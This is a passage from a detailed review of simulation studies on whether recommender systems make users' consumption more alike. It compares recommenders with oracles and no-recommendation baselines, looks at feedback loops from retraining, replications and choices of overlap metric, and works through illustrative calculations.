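This makes 900 combinations, and they ran 100 populations for each, for a total of nine million simulated users. To show the effect of one setting, they averaged over the other three. Catalogues of 100 and 500 items gave similar patterns.

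With so many users, the averages have very little random error. The results reliably describe how the model behaves, but their precision is not evidence that real people behave the same way.

### How recommendation affects one user's range and welfare

When ρ is 0, users learn nothing about neighbouring items from an item's value. They therefore have no reason to stay nearby, and the distance between one choice and the next is the same in all three conditions. When ρ is above 0, users without recommendations make the shortest moves, and these get shorter over time. Recommendation lengthens the moves, though not to the oracle's level. Without recommendation, the narrowing is stronger at higher values of ρ and γ.

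Some narrowing is sensible in this model. When ρ is above 0, good items cluster together, so even the oracle recommends more similar items than it would if values were unrelated. Users without recommendations narrow their choices too much, because they know much more about the items near their past choices than about the rest of the circle.

The second finding extends this to a user's whole consumption set, measured by the average distance between all the items in it. This within-user diversity falls in every condition when ρ is above 0, and it falls most without recommendation. The model thus reproduces the MovieLens finding that people's consumption narrows on its own, and that it narrows less for those who use recommendations.

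Recommendation raises welfare, the average true value of the items a user consumed, but by less as ρ increases. Users without recommendations do better at higher ρ because they learn more about other items from each one they try. Average welfare with recommendation hardly changes with ρ, and the oracle's welfare does not depend on it.

Narrow consumption is not always bad for users, as the fourth finding shows. Among risk-neutral users without recommendations, those who consume more varied items tend to be worse off. Users move to a distant part of the circle after a disappointing item and stay nearby after a good one, so a varied history often reflects disappointments. The correlation disappears when users are highly risk-averse, because any experience, good or bad, makes nearby items less uncertain and therefore more attractive. With recommendations, diversity and welfare are unrelated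 for risk-neutral users but positively correlated for highly risk-averse ones. Under the oracle, diversity and welfare are unrelated regardless of risk aversion.

### How recommendation affects overlap

Fifth, overlap is highest with recommendation, lowest without it, and in between with the oracle. It rises as β increases because users' tastes become more similar. With recommendation, it falls as ρ increases, but without recommendation it stays level or rises slightly.

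Recommendations therefore widen the range of items each person consumes and also make people more alike. Everyone hears about the same good items, many of them far from where a given user would have looked, so people who would have stayed in different parts of the circle end up consuming the same items.

The published charts plot overlap against β and against ρ. The scale reaches 0.20 on one and 0.10 on the other, so average overlap is modest. If two users have 20 items each, they share between six and seven at an index of 0.20, and between three and four at 0.10. Two users picking at random would share two, for an index of about 0.05. Even near the top of the larger scale, then, two typical users who receive recommendations have mostly different items.

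The 2019 version gives exact figures, averaged over 50 populations in which 50 users each chose 25 items from a catalogue of 1,000. The last row of the table gives the calculated result for random choice.

| Condition | Average value of items consumed | Average distance between a user's items, as a share of the circle | Mean pairwise Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
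| Recommendation | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.174 |
| Oracle | 2.24 | 0.24 | 0.035 |
| Random choice (calculated) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.013 |

Recommendation closes nearly half of the welfare gap between unaided users and the oracle, and more than half of the diversity gap. It also raises overlap between users to five times the oracle's level.

But the figure of 0.001 without recommendation cannot be right. Fifty users with 25 items each make 1,250 choices among only 1,000 items, so some users must share items. Even if the choices were spread as evenly as possible, 250 pairs of users would share an item. Each of those pairs would have a Jaccard index of 1/49, so the average over all 1,225 pairs would be 0.004, about four times the reported number. Either the table contains an error or the researchers calculated overlap differently from the formula they printed. Replacing 0.001 with the chance level of 0.013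 would not change the order of the three conditions, but a mistake in the calculation could also have affected the other two figures.

In the 2019 version, users also followed recommendations less often over time because they had learned more about their own tastes. When tastes were almost entirely personal, recommendations left users worse off than having none. This is strange because a user who weighs information correctly cannot expect more of it to make a single choice worse. Over a series of choices, though, more information could leave users worse off if it led them to explore less usefully. The later paper reports only gains from recommendation.

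### Why overlap is higher with recommendation than under the oracle

A system with less information makes users' consumption more alike than one with complete information does. A short calculation about users' first choices, which is an illustration and not from the paper, shows how this happens.

An item's true value to a user has three components:

- **The guess** is what the user initially believes about their own personal taste for the item.
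- **The surprise** is the difference between their actual personal taste and that guess.
- **The common part** is the same for all users.

Suppose that β is 1 and each component has a variance of 1. Guesses and surprises are independent between users, so two users' scores can share only the common part. The correlation between their scores for the same item is therefore the variance of the common part divided by the total variance of a score, or zero if the common part doesn't enter the scores.

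| Condition | What a user's score contains | Shared variance | Total variance | Correlation between two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | guess | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oracle | guess + surprise + common part | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Recommendation | guess + common part | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

The recommender reveals the common part but not the surprises. Knowing the common part leads users to choose more of the same items, while knowing the surprises would have made their choices less alike. The oracle reveals both. Without recommendation, users know neither, and their guesses are unrelated.

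For other values of β, the correlation is β²/(1 + β²) with recommendation and β²/(2 + β²) under the oracle. The following table uses the values of β from the simulations.

| β | Oracle | Recommendation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The difference is largest when β is about 1.2. If tastes are almost entirely personal, the common part barely influences anyone's choices. When tastes are almost entirely shared, people should be consuming the same things, so the oracle sends them to nearly the same items as the recommender does. Excess homogenisation therefore arises mainly in markets where general quality and personal taste both matter a lot.

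When ρ is 0, users learn nothing about untried items from the ones they consume, so they choose items in the order of their initial ranking, and overlap depends directly on the correlations. With β = 1 and 20 choices out of 200, two users share 2 items on average without recommendation, about 4.6 under the oracle and about 6.5 with recommendation. The Jaccard indices are roughly 0.05, 0.13 and 0.20. A bit less than half of the increase due to the recommender is in excess of the oracle's level.

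These levels depend on the assumption of equal variances. At β = 5 the same calculation gives an index of about 0.7 with recommendation, well beyond the scales of the published charts, which average over many settings. The calculation explains the order of the three conditions but predicts their levels poorly.

It also helps to explain the effect of ρ. With recommendation, a user who tries an item discovers the surprise in its value and, if ρ is above 0, gets a clue to the surprises in neighbouring items. The user's scores gradually come to include personal information that the recommender left out. Once two users have each tried a neighbour of some item, the correlation between their scores for that item is 1/(2 + ρ²). This is 0.44 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.36, close to the oracle's 0.33, when ρ is 0.9.

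Without recommendation, the value of a consumed item combines the surprise and the common part, so users also learn something about which areas are generally good. If two users have tried the same neighbour of an item, their scores for that item have a correlation of ρ²/(1 + 2ρ²), which is 0.17 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.31 when it is 0.9. But users rarely try the same items without recommendation, and the correlation is weaker when they have tried different ones. This fits the paper's finding that overlap without recommendation rises only slightly with ρ.

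### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The paper assumes that the model's recommender has enough data to determine the common part of every item exactly from the start, whereas real systems have to estimate quality from limited records.

Less accurate information could remove the excess entirely. Suppose the system's estimates capture only a fraction *c* of the variance in the common part, and users allow correctly for the error. In the illustration with β = 1, the correlation between two users' scores becomes *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is one half, this equals 1/3, the same as under the oracle. If *c* is smaller, users would be less alike than their true tastes would make them. If users instead trusted the estimates completely, the shared errors would make them more alike.

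Better personal information would also reduce the excess. The model's recommender gives everybody the same facts, much like a website that shows average ratings. Collaborative filters are designed to infer a user's personal tastes from other users' histories, but they could not do so here because personal tastes in the model are independent between users. If a system could also reveal a fraction *q* of the variance in the surprises, the correlation would be *c*/(1 + *q* + *c*), which exceeds the oracle's 1/3 only when *c* is greater than (1 + *q*)/2. For example, the correlation would be 0.40 for a recommender that captures 80% of the common part and 20% of the surprises, and 0.30 for one that captures 60% and 40%, so only the first would produce excess overlap.

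The condition without recommendation is just as idealised. Unaided users in the model have no idea which items are generally good. Real users read reviews, see advertisements and talk to friends, and the 2019 version acknowledges that such sources affect people's beliefs. If everyone already knew the common part from elsewhere, their scores would have a correlation of 1/2 before any recommendation. Recommendations that then revealed their personal tastes would lower it towards 1/3, making people less alike. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment on Spotify, found that more personalised recommendations made users less alike and narrowed each person's consumption, whereas the model predicts the opposite on both counts.

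The users are also short-sighted, always picking the item with the best score at that moment and never trying an unfamiliar one to learn from it. A user who planned ahead would sometimes try a distant item, because finding a good area early would improve many later choices. Such users would narrow their consumption less on their own, and recommendation would probably benefit them less.

The recommender has the correct common values throughout a run, and nothing the users do affects it. The model therefore leaves out the feedback loop that retraining creates, and any homogenisation from that loop would add to what Aridor and colleagues found.

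The circle is also a simplification, because every item has exactly two neighbours and all parts of the catalogue are equally crowded. Real catalogues have large genres, tiny ones and items that belong to several at once. Users' personal tastes are independent in the model, so the population has no groups such as jazz fans or metal fans. The model can therefore predict how average overlap changes, but not whether recommendations will sort people into separate camps, as Sunstein fears.

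## Simulated recommenders retrained on the choices they influenced

Aridor and colleagues' model leaves out the feedback loop that forms when engineers retrain a recommender on choices it has influenced. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes in general terms how skewed suggestions change what people choose, and how those choices skew the data for the next round of training.

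### How accepted recommendations become shared purchases

A collaborative filter may suggest an album to a customer because ten similar customers own it. If the customer buys the album, they now have it in common with all ten, and the filter becomes more likely to suggest it to the next customer.

Fleder and Hosanagar isolate this loop in a model with only two products, white and black. Customers arrive one at a time and buy one product each. A customer choosing alone buys white with probability *p*. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer follows the recommendation with probability *r*. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

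*p*(1 − *r*) + *r* if white is ahead, and *p*(1 − *r*) if black is ahead.

In the long run, white's share of sales settles at one of these two values. With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, they are 0.85 and 0.35. Fleder and Hosanagar calculate that white ends up at 0.85 about 73% of the time. In the other 27%, black gets an early lead and keeps it, although customers choosing alone would buy white 70% of the time. When customers have a stronger preference or pay less attention to the system, the favourite always wins. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.25, for example, white's share rises to about 0.93.

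In the same example, two customers choosing alone buy the same product with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Once the market has settled, the probability is about 0.75 if white won and 0.55 if black won, or 0.69 on average. The loop therefore usually makes purchases more alike, but it can make them slightly less alike when it reduces sales of a product that most people would have chosen anyway.

In Fleder and Hosanagar's larger simulated market, a basic collaborative filter raised the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.81. The market has 50 customers and 50 products on a two-dimensional map, and customers prefer products close to them. Each customer initially knows only some of the products, mostly those near the centre. A recommendation makes the customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily raises the chance that they buy it.

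Without the boost, the basic filter raised the Gini coefficient by only 1.4%, and a filter that gave popular products less weight lowered it by 1.4%. The loop is weak when recommendations only inform people, because customers who learn of a popular product often still prefer another. Even with the boost, recommending the single best seller to everyone concentrated sales no more than the basic filter did. Many customers ignored the best seller because it didn't suit them, whereas the filter suggested a local best seller to each group.

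To show how recommendations affected similarity, Fleder and Hosanagar drew the customers around a circle and joined any two whose purchases were positively correlated, with thicker lines for stronger correlations. The lines became denser after recommendations began. The drawing doesn't include an average, and the correlations count repeat purchases, which the Jaccard index ignores. But concentration also rose under the basic filter in a version where customers never bought the same product twice. In that version, a product's sales equal its number of buyers so, by the popularity identity, higher concentration means customers have more products in common if the amount each customer buys stays the same.

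### Users, items and lists in the 2018 simulation

Chaney and colleagues measured overlap directly and compared it with an oracle's. They studied what they call algorithmic confounding, which arises because records of what people chose reflect both their tastes and the recommendations they saw. A system trained on these records cannot easily separate the two.

Each item has a fixed utility for each user, which is the sum of two parts:

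utility = known part + unknown part

Users can judge part of an item's value to them before choosing it and discover the rest only by consuming it. The system observes neither part. In the simulations, the known part averages 98% of the total, so users are almost perfectly informed about any item they consider, and a recommender influences them almost entirely through the order in which it lists items. Aridor and colleagues' users, by contrast, start with poor guesses and benefit from information.

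The simulation calculates each user's utility for each item from 20 numbers describing the user's tastes and 20 describing the item's attributes, combining them as matrix factorisation does and adding a little random variation. Some tastes are much more common than others, but attributes are about equally common, so people with unusual tastes can still find items that suit them.

A user scores the item in position *n* of their list as

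score = *n*^(−0.8) × known utility

and consumes the item with the highest score. The first factor is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the second, 0.16 for the tenth and 0.03 for the hundredth. To beat the top item, the tenth must be worth more than six times as much to the user. Chaney and colleagues chose this discount to approximate the way people click on ranked lists, and their results held for other choices.

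Each simulated community has 100 users, who consume one item per step and never repeat an item. Ten new items arrive at every step, and the simulation mixes them into the lists at random. This stands in for everything people find without the recommender's help. Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ordering the other items:

| Recommender | What determines the order |
|---|---|
| Popularity | How many users have consumed the item so far |
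| Content filtering | How well the item's tags match tastes inferred from the user's past choices |
| Matrix factorisation | Scores learned from all users' past choices |
| Social filtering | What the user's contacts have consumed, weighted by how much the user seems to trust them |
| Random | Chance |
| Ideal | The item's true utility to the user |

The ideal recommender is the oracle. The social network links people with similar tastes, so social filtering has indirect information about tastes that does not depend on past recommendations. Content filtering has a similar advantage because the items' tags are fixed.

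The simulations begin with a start-up period in which the system shows the newest items in random order. In the single-training version, this lasts 50 steps, after which the system trains once and makes recommendations for another 50. In the retraining version, start-up lasts 10 steps, and the system retrains on all the data so far at each of the remaining 90. The paper also gives the length of each simulation as 1,000 steps, which doesn't match either version. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) used 100 steps when they rebuilt the simulation in *T-RECS*, which gives 1,000 items in total.

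### Nearest neighbours and the ideal comparison

Every trained recommender represents each user as a list of numbers, such as inferred tastes or links to other people. Chaney and colleagues used these lists to pair each user with their nearest neighbour. A pair's excess overlap is its Jaccard index minus the same pair's index in a parallel run with ideal recommendations. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) stress in *Simulation as Experiment* that the pairs can change at each retraining because the lists change.

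Pairing each user with their closest match can exaggerate the effect. A system that learns from past choices will tend to rate two users as similar if they happened to choose the same items, so this method favours pairs with unusually high overlap. The same two people may not happen to overlap as much in the ideal run. Using random pairs avoids this problem.

### Overlap after one training and under retraining

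When the recommenders were trained only once, overlap between nearest neighbours rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, overlap exceeded the ideal level under every recommender except the random one, and the gap kept growing as retraining continued.

The effect of training only once probably fades because the system can recommend only items from the first 50 steps, and each user can consume an item only once. As people use up the items at the top of their lists, the system can do less to steer them towards the same items. A retrained system can add new items to its recommendations. When a few users pick one of these, partly because it appeared near the top of their lists, retraining moves it up the lists of similar users.

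The comparison does not isolate the feedback loop, however. The retrained systems also made recommendations for 90 steps instead of 50, started with less data and had access to newer items, any of which could have changed overlap. A cleaner test would retrain two systems on the same schedule, one on choices it had influenced and the other on choices from similar users who saw random lists.

With random pairs, all the retrained recommenders except the random one again produced more overlap than the ideal. Popularity had the largest effect, as expected, since it gives everybody the same ranking. Matrix factorisation and social filtering came next, at similar levels, and content filtering had the smallest effect. These results are stronger evidence that whole communities became more alike, because the system did not influence which users were paired. But they are averages over only ten simulated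 communities for each recommender.

### What users gained or lost

The extra overlap did not bring a matching gain in utility. Under retraining, content and social filtering gave users more utility than random recommendations did, while popularity and matrix factorisation gave them less. When trained only once, matrix factorisation did better than random over the whole run. Matrix factorisation learns only from the record of choices. Chaney and colleagues suggest that content tags and social networks tie a system to facts that its recommendations do not alter.

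For every recommender, the users within each community who lost the most utility compared with the ideal generally had the largest excess overlap with their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may be worst affected, because a system that summarises everyone with a few numbers describes them poorly. They sorted users by utility, though, and did not check whether those who lost the most had unusual tastes. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) compared groups in a different simulation and found that the loop generally had a stronger effect on users in the minority.

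In this model, an item is worth the same to a user no matter how many others consume it, so the link between utility and overlap does not mean that sharing items made anyone worse off. Users lose utility only when they consume worse items. A recommender that misjudges a user's tastes may send them to worse items that their neighbour has also consumed, causing both the lost utility and the excess overlap.

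Subtracting the index under the ideal recommender strengthens this pattern. Suppose two users with mainstream tastes have an index of 0.40 under the ideal recommender and 0.50 in practice, while two users with rare tastes have 0.10 and 0.30. The second pair is further above its ideal level, by 0.20 compared with 0.10, although its members still have less in common. The most "homogenised" users in the results are therefore those furthest above their own ideal level, and they may not be the users with the most overlap.

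In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated market, customers ended up with products closer to their tastes when recommendations gave products only a small boost. With a large boost, they often bought a recommended product when a better match was available. The seller's total sales rose in both cases, so a firm that tracked only sales would not notice the poorer matches.

Standard tests on past data may miss the problem too. Chaney and colleagues generated one set of records with social filtering and another with matrix factorisation, trained both systems on 80% of each set and tested how well they predicted the rest. Each system scored better on the records it had helped to create. Social filtering gave users higher true utility in both cases, so the test on matrix factorisation's records ranked the worse system higher. Many researchers run such tests on public data from MovieLens, a site that uses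 collaborative filtering, so the data may favour that method.

One possible remedy is to weight the training data to correct for what the system had shown people. In a preliminary trial with retraining, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both raise utility and reduce homogenisation. The excess homogenisation in their main results therefore comes partly from training on people's choices as if the system had not influenced them.

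### Similar overlap with different concentration

Matrix factorisation could concentrate consumption more than content filtering did and still produce similar overlap between neighbours, because the popularity identity constrains only the total overlap across all 4,950 pairs of users in a community. The nearest-neighbour average uses at most 100 of those pairs.

Suppose, in two extreme cases, that 100 users each consume 20 items from a catalogue of 1,000. In the first case, the users form 50 pairs, and both members of a pair consume the same 20 items, which no other user consumes. In the second, all 100 users consume the same 20 items.

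| | Fifty couples | One crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard, nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| Mean Jaccard, all pairs | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient over the catalogue | 0 | 0.98 |

The nearest-neighbour average is the same in both, although the couples have almost nothing in common with anyone else. Their average overlap across all pairs is about what random choice would give. A milder version of this contrast would explain the results for the two recommenders. Content filtering can lead people with similar tastes to the same niche items, while matrix factorisation also leads people in different niches to the same hits. Matrix factorisation raised overlap between random pairs more than content filtering did, which fits this account.

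### The missing condition without recommendations

Chaney and colleagues write that recommenders homogenise behaviour "relative to the same platform without recommended content", but they never simulate that platform. All six conditions give users a ranked list. Even the random recommender affects choices, because the position discount draws each user towards the items at the top of their own list. Random lists therefore spread users across the catalogue, possibly more than their own searching would. The start-up period can't serve as the missing baseline either, because users see only the newest items during it.

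In this model, unaided users' choices would depend on how they find items. If they could look through the whole catalogue without a list, they would pick the items with the highest known utility. Because they know roughly 98% of every item's utility, their choices and overlap would be almost the same as under the ideal recommender. In Aridor and colleagues' model, by contrast, unaided users have much less in common than they do under the oracle. Real people fall between these cases. They can often tell whether they would like an item once they see it, but they see only a small part of the catalogue.

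Chaney (2021), in *Recommendation System Simulations*, says the two main difficulties in such research are modelling how users choose items and modelling how they find items without the recommender. She warns that a simulation that leaves out search, promotions and friends will overestimate the recommender's effect. She cites an estimate from Bing and Amazon data that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations. The 2018 simulation mixes in new items at random, which treats every recommender equally but cannot show how much users' consumption would have overlapped through friends or advertising.

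She also questions the oracle as a benchmark for practical decisions, because no firm can build one. A firm can choose how often to retrain and whether to correct for past recommendations, and a simulation can compare those options directly. Fleder and Hosanagar's market does include a real period without recommendations, in which customers know only some products, but it has no oracle, which is needed to measure excess homogenisation.

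## Replications and other definitions that change the simulated result

A second team needed months to rebuild Chaney and colleagues' retraining simulation, even though simulations are in principle easy to repeat because researchers control everything in them. Two recommenders had made users more alike than the oracle did, but they appeared to make users less alike when the second team paired users by a different rule.

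### Rebuilding the retraining simulation

T-RECS is a free Python package for simulating recommenders. Lucherini and colleagues tested it by rebuilding two published simulations, including the one by Chaney and colleagues. They wanted to know whether the findings would hold in a slightly different version, so they worked from the published description and did not ask for the original code.

The replication kept the original's 100 users, 20 dimensions of taste, ten new items per step and six recommenders. Its matrix factorisation came from an existing software library and differed from the original. It ran 400 simulated communities for each recommender instead of ten. In each trial, every recommender served the same users and items, so differences between the recommenders did not come from differences between communities.

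In the replication, as in the original, overlap between nearest neighbours rose much further above the ideal level with repeated retraining than after a single training. The single-training results differed slightly. In the original, overlap rose briefly and then returned to the ideal level. In the replication, it also rose at first under most recommenders, but then either fell or kept rising more slowly.

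The random recommender produced about as much overlap as the ideal one, even though random lists ignore people's tastes and ideal lists follow them exactly. The likely reason is how the simulation pairs users. A random recommender learns nothing about its users, so the neighbours it identifies are probably arbitrary pairs, and two arbitrary users consume few of the same items under either system.

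The replication is weaker evidence than one might expect from 400 trials. The published description was incomplete, and Lucherini and colleagues could not tell, for example, whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance. Such details affected the results, so they tried many versions and chose the one that came closest to the original findings. This shows that one plausible reading of the description produces the original pattern, but other readings may have been just as plausible. The original paper also did not report how much results varied between runs, which made it hard to tell whether small discrepancies were noise.

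### How one line of code reversed the result

In a separate paper, the same four researchers, Winecoff and colleagues, describe a version they had built by mistake. Chaney and colleagues pair users based on the recommender's representation of them, which changes with retraining. Winecoff and colleagues had first assumed that the pairs were based on users' true preferences, so the pairs would stay the same throughout the simulation and for every recommender. The two versions differ by one line of code among hundreds.

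Under the original rule, the recommenders homogenised users more than the ideal recommender did. Under the true-preference rule, matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised users less than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender homogenised them far more than the random one did. Both sets of results are averages over 400 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable.

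In an invented example of how this can happen, Maya and Leo love jazz, while Nora and Sam love metal. An ideal recommender leads Maya and Leo to the same three jazz albums, and Nora and Sam to the same three metal albums. The actual recommender has data only on what people chose during the start-up period, when Maya and Nora happened to pick the same pop album, and Leo and Sam the same folk album. It therefore treats Maya and Nora as similar and suggests a second pop album to both. It does the same for Leo and Sam with folk.

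| User | Ideal recommender | Actual recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | jazz 1, jazz 2, jazz 3 | jazz 1, pop 1, pop 2 |
| Leo | jazz 1, jazz 2, jazz 3 | jazz 1, folk 1, folk 2 |
| Nora | metal 1, metal 2, metal 3 | metal 1, pop 1, pop 2 |
| Sam | metal 1, metal 2, metal 3 | metal 1, folk 1, folk 2 |

The change in the mean Jaccard index depends entirely on which pairs the researcher averages:

| Pairing rule | Pairs | Ideal | Actual | Difference |
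|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender's representation | Maya and Nora, Leo and Sam | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| True preferences | Maya and Leo, Nora and Sam | 1 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| All pairs | All six | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.10 |

Total sharing is the same in both conditions because every album has exactly two listeners. The small difference over all pairs arises only because the ideal recommender concentrates the sharing in fewer pairs. The mean Dice index is 0.33 in both conditions.

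Pairing users the recommender treats as alike shows whether they end up with more in common than their tastes justify. Pairing users by true preferences shows whether people with similar tastes find the same things. In that case, overlap below the ideal level may mean that users are missing things they would like. Maya and Leo, for example, have less in common only because both are missing two jazz albums they would love. Researchers need random pairs or all pairs to find out whether the whole population has become more alike.

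Both ways of choosing a nearest neighbour bias the comparison between the actual and ideal runs. Pairs chosen by the recommender tend to have high overlap in the actual run, while pairs chosen by true preferences have high overlap in the ideal run, because the ideal recommender uses those same preferences. Almost any mistake by a real recommender will reduce the overlap of pairs chosen by true preferences.

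Random pairs avoid both problems. Chaney and colleagues found excess overlap in random pairs too, but Lucherini and colleagues repeated only the comparison between similar users. A researcher interested in similar users could instead use people's earlier choices to fix the pairs before recommendations begin. That would also work on a live service, where nobody can observe true preferences.

### When users consume similar but different items

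The Jaccard index counts two items as either identical or different, so it can miss changes in the items. Lucherini and colleagues extended their simulation by adding creators who make more of what users have recently chosen from them. Over 500 steps, the range of items each creator made narrowed under every recommender, including the random one.

Suppose two users each follow only one creator, and not the same one. If the creators' work becomes more similar, so does what the users consume, but their Jaccard index stays at 0. Lucherini and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the average attributes of the items two users consumed. They report that this distance rose above the ideal level under all the other recommenders, and take this as a sign of homogenisation. But a greater distance means that users are less alike, so either the reported result or the conclusion is backwards.

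Anwar and colleagues also compare genres instead of individual items. In their simulation, an item's genre is a point on a line, and each user has a favourite point, *p*. An item of quality *q* and genre *g* is worth *q* − |*p* − *g*| to that user. Users have only noisy estimates of quality and genre. They combine these with any information from the recommender, using weights the researchers fitted in ten practice worlds. Each of 1,000 users consumes one new item per round for 100 rounds, and five items join the catalogue each round.

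The researchers calculate the mean and variance of the genres each user consumed, and define

inter-user diversity = variance of the users' means

intra-user diversity = average of the users' variances

filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

homogeneity = 1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)

Intra-user diversity is a form of within-user diversity, but this "homogeneity" is very different from overlap. Suppose that there is one item at each point on the line, and that one user consumes items 1 and 3 while another consumes items 7 and 9. If both then switch to items 1 and 9, their sets become identical, yet homogeneity falls:

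| | {1, 3} and {7, 9} | {1, 9} and {1, 9} |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-user diversity | 9 | 0 |
| Intra-user diversity | 1 | 16 |
| Filter bubble effect | 9 | 0 |
| Homogeneity | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Jaccard index | 0 | 1 |

When everyone consumes the same number of items, the two diversities add up to the variance of all consumption pooled (10 in the first case and 16 in the second). Homogeneity in this sense is therefore high when the population as a whole consumes a narrow range of genres. Anwar and colleagues justify the formula by its correlation of 0.93 with the inverse of the standard deviation of all consumption. In an appendix, they try 1/(inter-user diversity + intra-user diversity) and get a correlation of 0.9999. A correlation this high is expected, because this version is the square of the inverse standard deviation.

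Inter-user diversity is the closest of these measures to overlap, though two users with the same average genre may still share no items.

### Seven algorithms and two diversities

Anwar and colleagues compared seven conditions that differed in what the system tells users about each item. The table shows how the two diversities changed relative to no recommendation.

| Algorithm | What users learn about an item | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity |
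|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | Nothing | Baseline | Baseline |
| True genre | Its exact genre | Higher | Lower |
| True quality | Its exact quality | Lower | Higher |
| Perfect | Its exact genre and quality | Higher | Lower |
| Consumption | How many people have consumed it | Much lower | Little change |
| SVD | The same count, with similar users weighted more heavily | Much lower | Little change |
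| Hybrid | Both counts | Much lower | Little change |

SVD is singular value decomposition, a method related to matrix factorisation that the system uses here to judge how similar users are. Like real recommenders, the last three algorithms learn from past consumption. Most users' favourite genres lie near the middle of the line, so items there get the most consumers. The high counts then make these items look attractive to everybody, which raises the counts further.

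Intra-user diversity changed little on average under these three algorithms because two opposite effects partly offset each other. Users with niche tastes consumed a wider range of genres because the counts drew them towards the middle, while users already near the middle consumed a narrower range.

Earlier researchers had treated narrow individual consumption and similarity between users as a trade-off, in which reducing one increases the other. Anwar and colleagues designed two more algorithms to show that a system can change both quantities in other ways:

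- **Binned consumption** compares an item's count only with those of other items in its genre, so that users learn about the hits in every genre. Inter-user diversity fell and intra-user diversity rose substantially. Users got about as much utility as they did from the ordinary algorithms based on past consumption.
- **Skewed top pick** recommends a quarter of the items, favouring good ones far from the middle. Both diversities rose, but users were about as well off as with no recommendation.

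Anwar and colleagues' perfect recommender made users less alike than they were when choosing alone, whereas Aridor and colleagues' oracle made users overlap more than they did without recommendations. The difference probably depends on what users know without recommendations. Aridor and colleagues' users know nothing about which items are generally good, so an oracle leads many of them to the same good items. Anwar and colleagues' users already have a rough idea of both quality and genre, and exact information helps them find good items close to their own tastes. The two teams also measured different things, so their results do not strictly contradict each other.

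### Giving every user the same choice rule

In all these simulations, every user in a population chooses by the same rule. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested this practice against the real histories of 2,461 people on MovieLens. They trained five recommenders on ratings from 2008 and then simulated the next two years in 24 periods of 30 days, retraining them each period. In every period, each simulated user saw ten films and chose some of them.

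The researchers tried 14 rules for how simulated users choose films. Some users always took the top two films on the list, others picked two at random, and others were more likely to choose films near the top. They compared the simulated choices with real ones using two measures. Choice alignment is the share of periods in which the simulated user chose at least one film that the real person rated highly in that period. Preference alignment is how closely the mix of genres in the simulated history matches the real one.

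No rule suited every user. With ItemKNN, the rule that most often gave the best preference alignment did so for only 25.8% of users. Under that rule, the chance of choosing a film fell steeply with its rank. Another rule had the highest average choice alignment with ItemKNN but gave the worst preference alignment for 43.3% of users. Choice alignment was low, averaging at most 4.2% of periods for any rule and recommender.

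Ungruh and colleagues then built a "mosaic" that gave each user whichever rule had worked best for them with ItemKNN. When they used it with the other four recommenders, average preference alignment slightly improved for three of them. The largest gain was from 0.873 to 0.878, where 1 is a perfect match. Even these gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose each user's rule using the same two years of ratings they tested it on.

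The study did not measure overlap between users, so it cannot show whether assuming that everyone chooses by the same rule exaggerates homogenisation. A simple calculation suggests that it could. Suppose everyone sees the same ten films. If they all take the top two, every pair of users has a Jaccard index of 1. If they all pick two at random, the average is about 0.14. If half of a large population follows each rule, the average is about 0.36, because only a quarter of pairs consist of two people who follow the top-two rule. Simulating everyone as taking the top two would therefore overstate overlap almost threefold.

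Chaney warned in 2021 that simple changes in such assumptions could drastically alter results. She suggested that the best choice rule for recommender simulations might be that people work down a list and take the first item that is good enough. In *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, Hazrati and Ricci noted that nobody had shown that any of the proposed rules produced choices close to real ones.

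More recent simulations let users behave in more varied ways. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, a user's attraction to popular items depends on how unevenly their past consumption is spread. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* uses a language model to simulate each user from a profile and a list of recent selections, and the simulated user can choose nothing if no item appeals.

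Simulations with unrealistic users can still be useful. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) includes "lazy" users who have no preferences and always accept the top suggestion, so their histories show what someone would consume by following the recommender alone. Winecoff and colleagues point to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which resembles no real place but shows that one simple preference about neighbours can be enough to divide a city. Such simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but their numbers are not estimates of how much real people's consumption overlaps.

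### Which findings survive a change of definition

Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders, online sharing and opinion, and found very little consistency in what they measured. This makes it hard to combine the results, but several studies do compare users under a recommender with users under an oracle:

| Source | Basis of comparison | Users under recommenders, relative to the oracle |
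|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Nearest neighbours in the recommender's representation | More alike with retraining |
| Chaney and colleagues | Random pairs | More alike with retraining |
| Lucherini and colleagues | Nearest neighbours in the recommender's representation | More alike with retraining |
| Winecoff and colleagues | Nearest neighbours in true preferences | Less alike for matrix factorisation and content filtering |
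| Aridor and colleagues | All pairs | More alike |
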